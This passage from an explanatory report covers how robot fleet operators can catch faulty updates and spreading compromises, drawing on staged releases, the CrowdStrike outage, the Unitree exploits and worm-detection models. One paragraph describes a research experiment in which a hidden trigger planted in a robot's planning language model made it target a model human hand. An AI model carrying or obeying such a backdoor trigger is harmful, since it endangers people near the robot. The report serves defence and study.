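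The average also moves. A fleet that grows by 5% in a month will have about 5% more stops, which looks the same as a fault that raises stops by 5%. Counting stops per hour driven solves this problem. Slow faults are harder to detect. If stops increase by 0.1% a day and the operator compares each day with the average of the previous four weeks, the difference never exceeds about 1.5%, even though the robots stop 44% more often after a year. A fixed baseline from a year earlier would reveal the increase, but the comparison would also include the effects of every legitimate change made during the year.

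Some faults change the pattern of stops but not their average number. A failing map server might freeze 40 robots at once on some days and have no effect on others. If an unrelated improvement lowers the ordinary count, the average could stay the same. *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) points out that most research on Poisson counts covers only changes in the mean, under the assumption that the counts remain Poisson afterwards. It proposes charts that engineers can adapt to other kinds of change.

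A fall in safety stops can be as dangerous as a rise. If a camera fault prevents robots from recognising people, they will make fewer stops, and a detector that checks only for increases will miss the change. A second CUSUM can check for decreases. It would detect a fall from 200 to 160 stops a day in about a day and a half, much the same delay as for the rise to 240.

A harmful change is hardest to detect when it leaves every count the same, as when Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes without stopping. An operator can add other measures, such as sudden braking, unusual routes or data sent to unfamiliar addresses. The threshold grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, so even hundreds of them would add little delay. But a measure helps only if someone has thought to include it and it responds to the harm in question.

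Some behaviour can be judged only by a person, and staff cannot watch every recording. Halme and Koivunen describe a rule for detectors that can observe only one stream at a time. The detector stays with a stream until its CUSUM either reaches the threshold or falls back to zero, and if it falls to zero, the detector moves to the next stream. Reviewers could do the same with software versions. They would score recorded trips from version 8.2 for as long as the trips looked worse than usual, and switch to version 8.3 once the running sum returned to zero. They would then spend most of their time on the versions that look suspicious, though they would probably still miss a fault that occurs once in thousands of trips.

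## Can a faulty update be caught before every robot has it?

An operator decides when each robot gets an update, so it can catch many faulty updates while only a few robots have them. Suppose new navigation software for the delivery robots, version 8.3, mistakes wet paving for a kerb. In a staged release, the operator would first test the software without letting it control a robot.

### The steps of a staged release

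The table shows one reasonable arrangement for the invented fleet of 4,000 robots.

| Step | What the operator measures | Who decides whether to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and replay | Collisions, failed deliveries, decisions that differ from the old version's | Test engineers |
| Shadow running | Disagreements between the two versions on live data | Test engineers and a safety engineer |
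| Canary group of 40 robots | Stops, requests for help, software crashes, missing heartbeats | A release manager who did not write the update |
| 400 robots, then 2,000 | The same figures, compared with robots on the old version | The release manager |
| All 4,000 robots | The same figures, compared with earlier weeks | Operations staff, who can order a rollback |

In a replay, engineers feed recordings of past trips to the new software and compare its decisions with what the robots did. Replaying a rainy day would show that version 8.3 stops at puddles that version 8.2 drove through. However, a replay becomes unreliable once the two versions decide differently. If the new software turns left where the robot went right, the recording has no images of the street on the left. A simulation can continue after the turn because it generates its own images, but it will reveal the puddle fault only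 if its wet paving is realistic enough.

In shadow running, the new version runs on working robots and computes what it would do, while the old version controls the motors. If each robot works ten hours a day, 400 robots provide 4,000 robot-hours of data a day with little risk to pedestrians. If the versions disagree once per robot-hour, there will be 4,000 disagreements a day, so staff would probably review the most serious ones and a random sample of the rest. Like a replay, shadow running cannot show what would have happened after a different decision. Running the new version also uses computing power, which could slow down the old one.

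The canary group is the first group of robots to act on the new version's decisions. If something goes wrong, the operator orders a rollback, a return to the old version. Rollback is quickest if each robot keeps the old version in a separate part of its storage. A robot should also roll back by itself if the new version fails to start, because it may then be unable to receive the operator's order. A rollback may not undo everything. For example, if version 8.3 has converted the robot's maps to a new format, version 8.2 may be unable to read them.

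It makes sense to let a program halt a release automatically but require a person to approve each new step. A mistaken halt delays the release, which does less harm than approving a faulty update that could reach thousands of robots.

### How much a canary group can show

Suppose version 8.3 also has a fault that occurs on average once per 1,000 robot-hours. The chance that it occurs at least once in *T* robot-hours is 1 − e^(−*T*/1000). The chance reaches 95% after 3,000 robot-hours, which is 75 hours, or seven and a half working days, for each of 40 robots. If the whole fleet had the update, the fault would occur about 40 times a day.

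A single event is enough evidence of a faulty update only if it never happens with the old version. A robot driving down a flight of steps might qualify, but an unexplained stop would not, because the invented fleet already has one per 200 robot-hours. The canary group would have about 15 ordinary stops in 3,000 robot-hours, with a standard deviation of 3.9, so three more would not stand out.

To detect this fault reliably by counting stops, the operator needs about 59,000 robot-hours of data, 20 times as much as for an event that never happens normally. The expected count is then 297 stops without the fault and 356 with it. A limit of 325 would give a false alarm in about 5% of releases without the fault and catch about 95% of releases with it. Collecting that much data would take 40 robots about five months, or 400 robots 15 days.

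The next table shows what a 19-day release could reveal, if the fault causes an event that never happens normally.

| Stage | Duration | Total robot-hours by the end | Rarest fault with a 95% chance of appearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 robots | 8 days | 3,200 | Once per 1,100 robot-hours |
| 400 robots | 8 days | 35,200 | Once per 11,700 robot-hours |
| 2,000 robots | 3 days | 95,200 | Once per 31,800 robot-hours |

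Even this release would more likely than not miss a fault as rare as the one behind Waymo's June recall. That fault had about one known case per 180,000 car-hours, assuming each car drove ten hours a day.

The canary group must also cover the places and conditions in which the fleet works. Suppose the fault occurs only on cobblestones, where 5% of the robots work, and appears there once per 1,000 robot-hours. Of 40 randomly chosen robots, about two would work on cobblestones, providing 150 of the group's 3,000 robot-hours, and the chance of seeing the fault would be about 14%. If the operator chose 20 of the 40 robots from cobbled districts, the chance would rise to 78%. If it chose all 40 from a city without cobblestones, the chance would be zero.

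Weather causes the same problem. In a dry week, the operator would not discover that version 8.3 mistakes wet paving for a kerb, however many hours the robots ran. They would have to wait for rain or include robots in a wetter city.

An operator also cannot make up for a shorter test by using more robots. Running the update on all 4,000 robots for 45 minutes would also provide 3,000 robot-hours, but it would expose the whole fleet and would not reveal a program that slowly fills the robot's memory and crashes after ten hours.

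### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best-documented failure of an update without a staged release involved ordinary computers. The security company CrowdStrike makes a program, the Falcon sensor, that looks for signs of attack on its customers' machines. Besides updating the program, the company sends out small content files that describe suspicious behaviour and contain configuration data rather than code.

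CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch that had been in the program since February. The company had added a new type of detection rule with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the program then did not read a 21st value. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard there, and so did the first content files sent to customers.

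On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a file with a specific criterion in the 21st field. A checking program, the Content Validator, passed the file because it was written to expect 21 values. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read a value beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. A robot could have the same kind of fault if a new map needed a field that the robot's software had never used.

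CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC to collect telemetry on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It withdrew the file at 05:27, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. In those 78 minutes the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, an average of about 109,000 a minute. Doan and Day (2024) reported the total, which is Microsoft's count, the next day in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*.

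Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. According to CrowdStrike, the number of Windows sensors online ten days later was about 99% of what it had been before the update. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

CrowdStrike would almost certainly have caught the fault if it had first sent the file to a canary group, a small share of machines that are checked before the rest are updated. A machine with the new file crashed the next time Windows notified CrowdStrike's sensor of a certain kind of communication between programs, so a few hundred machines would probably have been enough. With a canary group of 1%, the fault would have affected about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

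By August 2024, CrowdStrike had changed its release system so that each new set of detection rules goes to a canary group and then to larger and larger groups. The company collects telemetry at each stage before continuing, and can roll back the release. Customers can also choose where and when their machines receive content updates. CrowdStrike also added automated tests that use a specific criterion in every field, and hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

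It also added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. This may be as important as the staged release, because the check would have kept the same file from crashing any machines, while staging only limits how many crash.

### What staging misses

A staged release can miss a fault that depends on the date. If version 8.3 cannot handle 29 February, every stage of a release in November will go well, and all 4,000 robots will fail together months later. A security certificate that expires after the release can cause the same kind of failure. Engineers can look for such faults by running the software in a simulation with the clock set forward.

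Rare events that affect many robots at once are also unlikely to happen during a release. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked in smaller outages before the San Francisco blackout overwhelmed the staff who answered them. Forty canary robots might not have overwhelmed those staff even in a full blackout, because they could have sent only 40 requests at once. To test for this kind of overload, an operator would have to simulate requests from the whole fleet.

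Changes on the operator's servers can bypass staging. If the maker corrects the map server, every robot uses the new maps at once, whatever software version it has. The operator can avoid this by running a second copy of the server with the change and connecting 40 robots to it first. The operator would also have to do this for every server setting that affects how robots behave, including those that staff consider too minor to test.

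Some faults rarely appear until many robots have the update. Suppose two robots with version 8.3 each wait for the other to pass on a narrow pavement, while a robot with version 8.2 always goes first. If 1% of the fleet has version 8.3 and robots meet at random, one meeting in 10,000 involves two updated robots. At 10% it is one in 100, and at 50% it is one in four. The operator could find this fault sooner by putting a canary group in one small district, where its robots would meet often. But that group cannot cover the fleet's range of conditions, so the operator would also need a second group spread across the fleet.

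After the last stage, the operator has no robots left on the old version for comparison. Keeping 200 robots on version 8.2 for a few more weeks would make it easier to notice a fault that builds up slowly.

### When a security patch cannot wait

Spreading a release over 19 days is risky if the update closes a security hole that intruders already know about. If the chance of an attack is 1% a day, the chance of at least one attack in 19 days is about 17%. The release can also increase the danger, because anyone who obtains the patched software from a canary robot can compare it with the old version and find the hole.

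A short staged release is still much better than none. The operator could send the patch to 40 robots for one hour, then to 400 for three hours, and then to the rest. The first two stages give 1,240 robot-hours, enough for a 95% chance of seeing an abnormal event that occurs once per 400 robot-hours. They would miss many rarer faults but catch one like CrowdStrike's, which crashes machines soon after they receive the update. CrowdStrike designed its content files for fast delivery because attackers' methods change quickly, but a file that only collects telemetry could probably have waited a few hours.

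The operator can also gain time by closing the hole another way, such as switching off the robots' Bluetooth until the patch has been through all the stages. A patch with no new features is easier to test.

Rolling back a security patch restores the vulnerability it fixed. An intruder could use the rollback function to do this deliberately, so some devices refuse to install older software. If robots with this restriction receive a faulty patch, the operator has to write and send a corrected version while the robots keep misbehaving or stand still.

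### Rules on vehicle software updates

The main international rule is UN Regulation 156, which has been in force since January 2021. It covers cars, goods vehicles, trailers and agricultural vehicles whose software can be updated. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), the Spanish version from the UN's economic commission for Europe, sets out what a manufacturer must do:

- identify which vehicles an update is for, and confirm before release that it is compatible with their last known hardware and software
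- record the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, and that it has passed verification and validation
- protect updates against tampering
- ensure that a vehicle can restore its previous software or enter a safe state if an update over the air fails or is interrupted.

An approval authority assesses the manufacturer's update process and issues a certificate valid for up to three years.

These rules do not require a staged release, so a manufacturer could validate an update, record the result and send the update to every compatible vehicle on the same day. Validation can miss a fault, as it did when CrowdStrike's faulty file passed the company's validator. The rollback requirement applies only when an installation fails or is interrupted, so it would not cover an update that installs correctly and then makes the car drive into closed lanes.

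The regulation counts a package that changes a vehicle's configuration as a software update, so a file like CrowdStrike's would probably be covered if a manufacturer sent it to cars. A change that stays on the operator's servers probably would not be covered, because the regulation defines software as part of an electronic control system.

Amendments to UN Regulation No. 156 became binding on 4 June 2026 for all countries that apply it, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l’ONU n° 156* (2026). They mainly concern the identification numbers that link a vehicle's software to its approval, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) explains. In the EU, the regulation already applied to new vehicle types. On 7 July 2026 it began to apply to all new complete vehicles whose makers send updates after registration that affect approved features, according to the British Vehicle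 Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

The regulation does not cover most of the fleets discussed so far. The United States and China are not parties to the agreement behind it, so it does not bind Waymo or Baidu in their home countries. Its vehicle categories do not include pavement delivery robots. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that UN expert groups think these robots may need their own category.

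A separate UN regulation on driverless vehicles may eventually matter more. UNECE's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but it is not yet in force because countries have six months to object. Manufacturers will need a safety management system and a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. They would presumably have to show that the argument still holds after an update changes how the vehicle drives.

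CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall* describes a joint notice on vehicle approval, recalls and over-the-air updates that China's industry ministry and market regulator issued in February 2025. Electric-car makers now need official approval for such updates if they concern autonomous driving, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *China mandates regulatory approval for EV over-the-air updates*. One aim is to prevent makers from using updates to hide defects. Approval adds a check by someone outside the company, but it could delay an urgent patch.

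A mandatory Chinese standard for vehicle software updates and a voluntary one for carrying out recalls through updates both took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ResearchInChina's *Smart Car OTA Industry Report, 2025-2026*. The report is a market-research summary, so it is weaker evidence than the standards themselves.

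## How would a compromise that spreads between robots show itself?

An operator can halt a faulty update because the update has to go through the operator's servers. A compromise that passes directly from one robot to the next bypasses those servers, so the operator has no release to halt and may have no record of the spread. Researchers have found flaws in commercial robots that would allow this, but the evidence of actual spread comes from a few small tests.

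### The evidence from Unitree robots

On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a set of flaws in Unitree's robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the flaws affect two four-legged models, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1, and give an intruder within Bluetooth range complete control of the robot. The researchers called the exploit "wormable" because a compromised robot could search for others in range and take them over by itself. They inferred this from the flaws; their published demonstration only restarted a robot.

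The US government's National Vulnerability Database (2025) classes one of the flaws as command injection, in which a program executes text that it should treat as data. Its entry *CVE-2025-60250* (2025) records another as a hard-coded cryptographic key. If many robots share such a key, it protects none of them once somebody has extracted it from one.

All Unitree models run software derived from the same codebase, according to the database. A compromise could therefore pass from a robot dog to a humanoid, or between robots with different owners. A university with three Unitree robots and a police force with one might each see a single odd restart. Neither would have reason to suspect an outbreak, so the maker may be the only organisation able to see the pattern.

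The security firm DARKNAVY reportedly demonstrated an attack spreading between robots in late 2025. According to OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*, compromised robots at the GEEKCon event in Shanghai passed the attack to other units. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* adds that the team took over a humanoid with spoken commands, and that within minutes this robot used short-range radio to take over another that was offline.

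Both accounts are second-hand. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a DARKNAVY demonstration for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, in which a Unitree humanoid stopped responding to its controller after about a minute and rushed at the reporter. The article mentions no second robot. *Skynet Starter Kit*, in which Qu and colleagues summarise DARKNAVY's research, does not mention one either, although it covers flaws in the robots' short-range radio, their AI agents and Unitree's cloud service.

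The best-documented test came in August 2026, when Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, a new set of flaws in Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that he reproduced them on four robots. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that he tested the spread on only two robots in one room. The flaws included memory and file-handling errors on the robot and a missing ownership check in Unitree's cloud service that would let any account holder get the secret key of somebody else's robot.

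A test with two robots in a room can show that a compromise can pass between robots, but not how quickly it would move through a city, where robots pass each other briefly and run different software versions. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* similarly says that UniPwn's spread would depend on how owners configure, patch and use their robots. There appears to be no public record of a robot-to-robot outbreak outside a test, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened, because few owners would know how to recognise one.

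Unitree responded much better to UniBLEed than to UniPwn. Makris and Finisterre contacted the company about UniPwn in May 2025, but it stopped answering in July, so they went public. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Qiao reports that it set up a security department in the second half of that year. In July 2026, a month before Laflamme published UniBLEed, Unitree added the missing ownership check, which stopped his demonstration from working in its original form. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that firmware released on 1 September blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked this.

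### When one account reaches thousands of robots

A single intruder can also reach many robots without the compromise spreading between them. In February 2026, for example, about 7,000 of DJI's Romo vacuum cleaners responded to one user through the company's command service.

Shark's vacuum cleaners had a similar flaw. Each one used a digital certificate to identify itself to Amazon's cloud, but according to Modern Robotics & A.I., someone with the certificate from one machine could also send commands to others in the same cloud region. The researcher who found the flaw tested it on his own two vacuum cleaners. He then watched one region for 24 hours and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers, about 674,000 of them from machines that sent a reply associated with the command feature. These counts indicate how many machines may have been exposed, and there is no public evidence that criminals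 used the flaw.

A compromise that spreads by radio would look different to an operator from an intrusion into the command service. It starts with one robot and spreads to others, moving from place to place as robots meet. An intruder in the command service can reach robots in Berlin and Boston in the same second, and the commands may appear in the server's log. The repair also differs, because a flaw in the robots' own software has to be patched on every robot, whereas Shark's maker closed the hole on its servers and owners did not have to install anything.

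UniBLEed combined the two. The compromise spread by Bluetooth, but it needed a key from the cloud service for each new robot, so a change on Unitree's servers could interrupt it.

### How fast a compromise could grow

Epidemiologists have a simple model for the spread of an infection, and Zou, Gong and colleagues (2005), in *The Monitoring and Early Detection of Internet Worms*, apply it to computers. If *I* is the number of affected machines, *N* is the number of vulnerable ones and β is the rate at which one machine affects any particular other machine, then:

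d*I*/d*t* = β*I*(*N* − *I*)

Growth therefore depends on the number of affected machines that can pass the compromise on and the number that can still receive it. At the start, nearly all machines are unaffected, so *N* − *I* is close to *N* and the growth is exponential, with a rate *r* = β*N*. If it starts with one machine, the solution is:

*I*(*t*) = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)e^(−*rt*))

Suppose a compromise starts with one robot in the invented fleet of 4,000, and the number of compromised robots doubles every 10 minutes. The growth rate *r* is then ln 2 / 10, or about 0.069 per minute. The doubling time is made up because nobody has measured one for robots.

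| Minutes since the first robot | Affected robots | Share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.05% |
| 30 | 8 | 0.2% |
| 53 | 40 | 1% |
| 88 | 400 | 10% |
| 120 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 151 | 3,600 | 90% |
| 186 | 3,960 | 99% |

The compromise takes 53 minutes to reach the first 1% of the fleet and another 67 minutes to reach half. At that point, it is spreading to about 70 more robots a minute. A half-hour investigation before acting would allow little further spread if it began at minute 10, but if it began at minute 88, the number of affected robots would rise from 400 to about 1,900 before it ended.

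A larger fleet gives little extra time. With 40,000 robots instead of 4,000, the compromise would reach half the fleet only 33 minutes later. The doubling time matters much more. If the number of affected robots doubled daily, the compromise would take more than five days to reach 1% of the 4,000 robots and 12 days to reach half.

The times in the table are also less certain than they look, because they depend heavily on when the first affected robot happens to meet another. If the timing of meetings is random, the compromise takes between about 104 and 162 minutes to reach half the fleet in nine cases out of ten. In Zou and colleagues' simulations of an internet worm, most of the variation between runs also came from the beginning.

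### Who meets whom

The simple model assumes that every machine can contact every other directly. Zou and colleagues warn that it does not suit worms that follow existing connections, such as those that spread by email. It does not suit worms that spread over Bluetooth either, because the signal typically reaches only tens of metres.

We can describe such spread with a contact graph, which has a dot for each robot and a line between any two that come close enough, for long enough, to pass the compromise on. Whether an outbreak grows depends on *R*, the average number of robots that each affected robot takes over before somebody isolates or repairs it. If *R* is below 1, the outbreak shrinks with each generation and dies out after reaching 1/(1 − *R*) robots on average, which is five robots when *R* = 0.8.

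In the example with a 10-minute doubling time, an affected robot initially takes over another robot about every 14 minutes. If the operator could isolate each affected robot after 10 minutes on average, *R* would be about 0.7 and the outbreak would usually end after a few robots. If affected robots went unnoticed for ten hours, *R* would start at about 42. Patching half the fleet would lower it only to 21, and the operator would have to patch almost 98% of the robots to bring it below 1.

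Robots that share a depot form a cluster in the contact graph because each one is near the same neighbours every night. After the first few takeovers, most of an affected robot's neighbours are already affected, so growth slows. In a large warehouse where robots can only reach those beside them, the affected area would grow outwards from its edge, and the number of affected robots would rise roughly with the square of the time.

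Robots that travel between depots link these clusters. Suppose the invented fleet has 100 depots with 40 robots each, and a compromise that enters a depot soon affects all 40. If each robot has a 1% chance per day of spending long enough near a robot from another depot to pass the compromise on, an affected depot averages 0.4 such meetings a day. If staff find and clean each affected depot after one day, it passes the compromise to an average of 0.4 other depots (*R* = 0.4), and the outbreak reaches about 1.7 depots on average, or 67 robots. If they need five days, *R* is 2. The outbreak then has about an 80% chance of spreading widely, and if it does, it will reach about 80% of the depots.

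The limit in this example is two and a half days, after which *R* exceeds 1. A repair workshop that receives robots from all the depots could shorten that limit a lot, because robots from different depots might stand next to each other there for hours. It would make sense to keep their radios off in the workshop and check their software before they leave.

Giving each robot its own cryptographic keys also removes routes by which a compromise can spread, because an intruder who extracts one robot's key cannot use it on another. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) contrasts Boston Dynamics' Spot, which has separate keys for each device, with Unitree robots, which have had credential flaws that affected whole fleets.

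There is little research on protecting robot fleets from such outbreaks. Sabouri's survey covers 130 publications on remotely controlled four-legged robots, but identifies only 15 sources as peer-reviewed work with direct evidence from such robots. Its six categories of attack range from jamming to false sensor input, and none specifically covers spread from robot to robot. Protections for the communication link are in use, but most defences for a robot's perception and its operator are still experimental.

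### Looking for steady growth

Zou and colleagues developed a way to recognise internet worms, such as Code Red, by their growth. Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers on 19 July 2001. Worms of this kind find new computers to infect by sending messages to internet addresses, many of which belong to no computer. Monitors can count the messages that arrive at these unused addresses, which should receive hardly any legitimate traffic.

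An alarm based only on the number of messages would also react to harmless bursts, so the researchers look at the trend. A spreading worm multiplies by about the same factor in each interval, while other disturbances usually jump and then level off or fade. The table shows invented counts of unexpected radio contacts between robots, after subtracting the usual number. The last two columns show how many times the count doubled since the previous row.

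| Time | Spreading compromise | Harmless burst | Doublings, compromise | Doublings, burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| 10:10 | 20 | 75 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 10:20 | 41 | 160 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 10:30 | 79 | 155 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 10:40 | 160 | 158 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

At 10:20, a simple count would make the burst look four times as serious as the compromise. At 10:40, the counts are nearly equal, but only the compromise is still growing.

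Real counts are noisy, so the detector estimates their growth rate with a Kalman filter. At each step, the filter predicts the next measurement from its current estimate, compares the prediction with the actual value and corrects the estimate by part of the difference. The correction is larger when the estimate is uncertain and smaller when the measurements are unreliable. If the estimated growth rate settles at a positive value, the detector reports a worm. If it approaches or fluctuates around zero, the detector treats the disturbance as noise.

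In a simulation of the Code Red worm, the monitors covered about one internet address in 4,000 and counted messages once a minute. The filter started at minute 128, after the count had been more than twice its usual level for three minutes in a row. By minute 157 its estimate had settled, with 0.3% of the vulnerable computers infected. The other 99 runs gave similar results. Judging by its settings, the simulated worm doubled about every 23 minutes, so the filter needed little more than one doubling to detect it.

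Zou and colleagues tried three versions of the filter. The one that used the logarithm of the count did best because its errors shrink as the worm grows. They also simulated Slammer, a worm that could finish spreading in about ten minutes, with counts taken more often, at intervals of one to several seconds.

### What would have to change for robots

Robots that spread a compromise by Bluetooth would not send messages to unused internet addresses, so an operator could instead install radio receivers in depots, along with decoys that imitate a robot waiting to be set up. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a decoy, so even one attempt would be suspicious. A compromised robot can alter its own telemetry but not the receivers' records.

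The receivers should be in as many places as possible. Zou and colleagues found this crucial for detecting worms like Blaster, which scan neighbouring addresses in order, because monitors concentrated in one address range can miss most of the activity. Similarly, 40 receivers in one depot would miss an outbreak across town that one receiver in each of 40 depots might catch.

Small numbers are a bigger problem, because 0.3% was about 1,100 computers in the Code Red simulation but is only 12 robots in a fleet of 4,000. If the receivers counted 5 unexpected contacts in one interval and 10 in the next, the increase could easily be chance. An increase from 40 to 80 would be about 3.6 standard deviations, and much less likely to be chance. A detector for robots would therefore probably work only if a larger share of the fleet was affected, or if the receivers recorded many attempts from each affected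 robot.

The filter also tests for a constant growth rate. If the test is strict, it might reject a compromise that spreads outwards through a warehouse, because that kind of spread slows down as it grows. The filter can also raise a false alarm in the morning, when thousands of robots leave their docks and contacts between them rise. The operator could subtract the usual count for each time of day and accept a growth rate that falls slowly, but the detector would then give more false alarms. The detector might also need to run with several intervals at once, from minutes to days, because nobody knows the speed of an outbreak in advance.

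One of Zou and colleagues' formulas would be useful in almost any fleet. Receivers notice an affected robot only when it happens to contact them, so the number identified lags behind the true number. If *p* is the chance of noticing an affected robot in one interval, and the total identified rises from *C*₁ to *C*₂, the estimated true number at the start of the interval is:

*I* = *C*₁ + (*C*₂ − *C*₁)/*p*

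Suppose the receivers have a 10% chance of detecting each affected robot in ten minutes, and the total identified rises from 8 to 14 in that time. The estimate is 8 + 6/0.1, or 68 robots, far more than the 14 that staff know about. The estimate is rough, because two more identifications would raise it to 88. It also assumes that all affected robots are equally likely to be detected, so it would be too low if many of them were far from any receiver.

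### Signs on the robots and their network

Operators can see a compromise spreading only if it leaves signs they can count. The table lists possible signs of a takeover, based mainly on the Unitree cases.

| Sign | Possible source of evidence | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A robot sends setup requests to other robots | Radio receivers and decoys | A technician is setting up a new robot nearby |
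| A robot joins an unfamiliar Wi-Fi network | Radio receivers, the robot's network log | Somebody has replaced a router |
| One account requests the keys of many robots | The maker's cloud log | A dealer is preparing a delivery |
| A robot restarts without an order | A gap in heartbeats, the time since start-up | A flat battery |
| Startup files have changed | Attestation, inspection by a technician | An undocumented repair |
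| A robot does not install updates | Attestation, inspection by a technician | Full storage or a poor connection |
| A robot ignores its controller | A complaint from its user | A fault in the controller |

A compromise that restarts each robot it takes over would be easy to notice. If each robot in the invented fleet restarts unexpectedly once every 100 days, the fleet averages 40 unexpected restarts a day, and five or more within one ten-minute interval would occur by chance about once in 21 months. A compromise that doubles every 10 minutes would spread to 8 more robots between minutes 30 and 40, restarting each of them. An alarm set at five restarts per interval would go off at minute 40, when 16 robots, or 0.4% of the fleet, were affected.

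The order of events can provide even stronger evidence. If the compromise spreads by short-range radio, each robot should show its first sign soon after being near an affected one. Suppose 20 robots restart in one afternoon, and 15 of them had been within 20 metres of an already affected robot in the previous half hour. If an ordinary robot had a 10% chance of being that close, coincidence would account for about 2 of the 20, and 15 would be almost impossible.

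The 10% figure must come from robots that were on the same streets in the same hour but did not restart, because robots that meet usually share local conditions too. The operator also needs position records from before the outbreak, preferably from equipment outside the robots. Even a clear link between meetings and restarts is not enough to diagnose a compromise, because some design bugs also appear when robots meet.

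### A compromise that waits

An intruder can compromise robots without restarting them or changing how they behave. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that hostile code could hide in a robot's startup routine and, without the owner's knowledge, send out data and block new firmware. The robot would otherwise work as usual, so even the most sensitive detector of abnormal state changes would find nothing.

If the code in the 4,000-robot example waited three hours before acting, it would first reach almost 99% of the fleet. The operator's behavioural monitors would then show a sudden change in nearly every robot, while the earlier spread would be visible only in other data, such as radio contacts.

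Learned control models can also hide a dormant compromise. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (2026) describes an experiment at Binghamton University in which researchers planted a hidden trigger in the language model that planned a robot's tasks. When asked to cut an apple, the robot planned to do so, but when the request also contained a two-letter trigger, it picked up a plastic knife and targeted a model of a human hand. This compromise did not spread between robots, but a maker that sent such a model to its whole fleet would distribute the trigger to every robot. The team also built a program that checks each step of a plan in context. They describe it as "reasonably accurate" at recognising harmful plans, but it can only intervene once the trigger has produced one.

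To find dormant code, the operator has to examine the software instead of the behaviour. Attestation can reveal changed files unless the intruder has reached the protected hardware it relies on. A robot's acceptance of a file is weaker evidence that the file is unaltered. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), intruders could alter Unitree firmware updates and the robots might still accept them. The flaw appeared to affect all the company's current products in February 2026.

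Dormant code that is still spreading may be detectable from its radio contacts. Once it stops spreading, those contacts stop too, and without attestation the operator has to rely on spot checks, as it does for false telemetry. If 1% of the 4,000 robots carry the code, technicians would have to inspect almost 300 randomly chosen robots for a 95% chance of finding it.

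## How would responders tell a design bug from a spreading compromise?

When hundreds of robots misbehave at once, the right repair depends on the cause. A design bug is an unintended flaw in the robots' software or hardware. The operator can often end its effects by using the command service to order the robots to restore their previous software version. If an intruder controls the command service, that order may never reach the robots. If a compromise is spreading by radio, the order may arrive but have no lasting effect, because the next compromised robot to pass can take over the restored one again.

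Operators of factories and waterworks have the same problem. For *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020) interviewed 19 researchers, security experts and plant engineers about industrial control systems (ICS), the computers that run such plants. Eighteen either had not adopted a method for telling an attack from a fault or had never come across an algorithm that was even nearly robust at it. Operators who mistake a faulty sensor for an attack may shut the plant down for hours, and if they mistake an attack for a fault, they may keep it running and order spare parts.

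Responders often cannot tell a design bug from a compromise by the readings alone. At a test installation for water distribution, a statistical detector could not distinguish an attack that caused a leak from a fault that resembled one. *Next Generation Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) warns that an intruder can also make healthy parts appear faulty, which leads the operator to choose the wrong recovery plan. At a water-treatment test plant, a few motorised valves failed intermittently with no attack under way, and *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) calls for more research on distinguishing such failures from attacks.

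Ahmed and colleagues propose ten approaches, mostly untested. One relies on cause and effect. If the valve that fills a tank fails, the flow meter's reading changes, but a faulty flow meter doesn't affect the valve. Similarly, if a delivery robot's wheel motor fails, its speed and battery current readings both drop. If both drop while a street camera shows the robot still driving, either two sensors have failed together or somebody has falsified the data.

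One faulty update can change thousands of robots at once, so another of their proposals would mislead a fleet operator. They expect faults to strike devices at random and attacks to change several devices at once. To tell faults from attacks, responders need evidence of what the affected robots have in common.

### Six kinds of evidence

The table shows what responders should expect under each diagnosis.

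| Evidence | Design bug | Compromise of the command service | Spreading compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of onset | A step after a shared event, or scattered cases if the trigger is rare | Usually a step, but the intruder can choose any shape | Roughly exponential growth at first |
| Common factor | Software version, configuration or place | The account or server that sent the orders | Recent contact with an affected robot |
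| Command records | Ordinary orders | Orders that no authorised person gave, or gaps in the log | No order that explains the behaviour |
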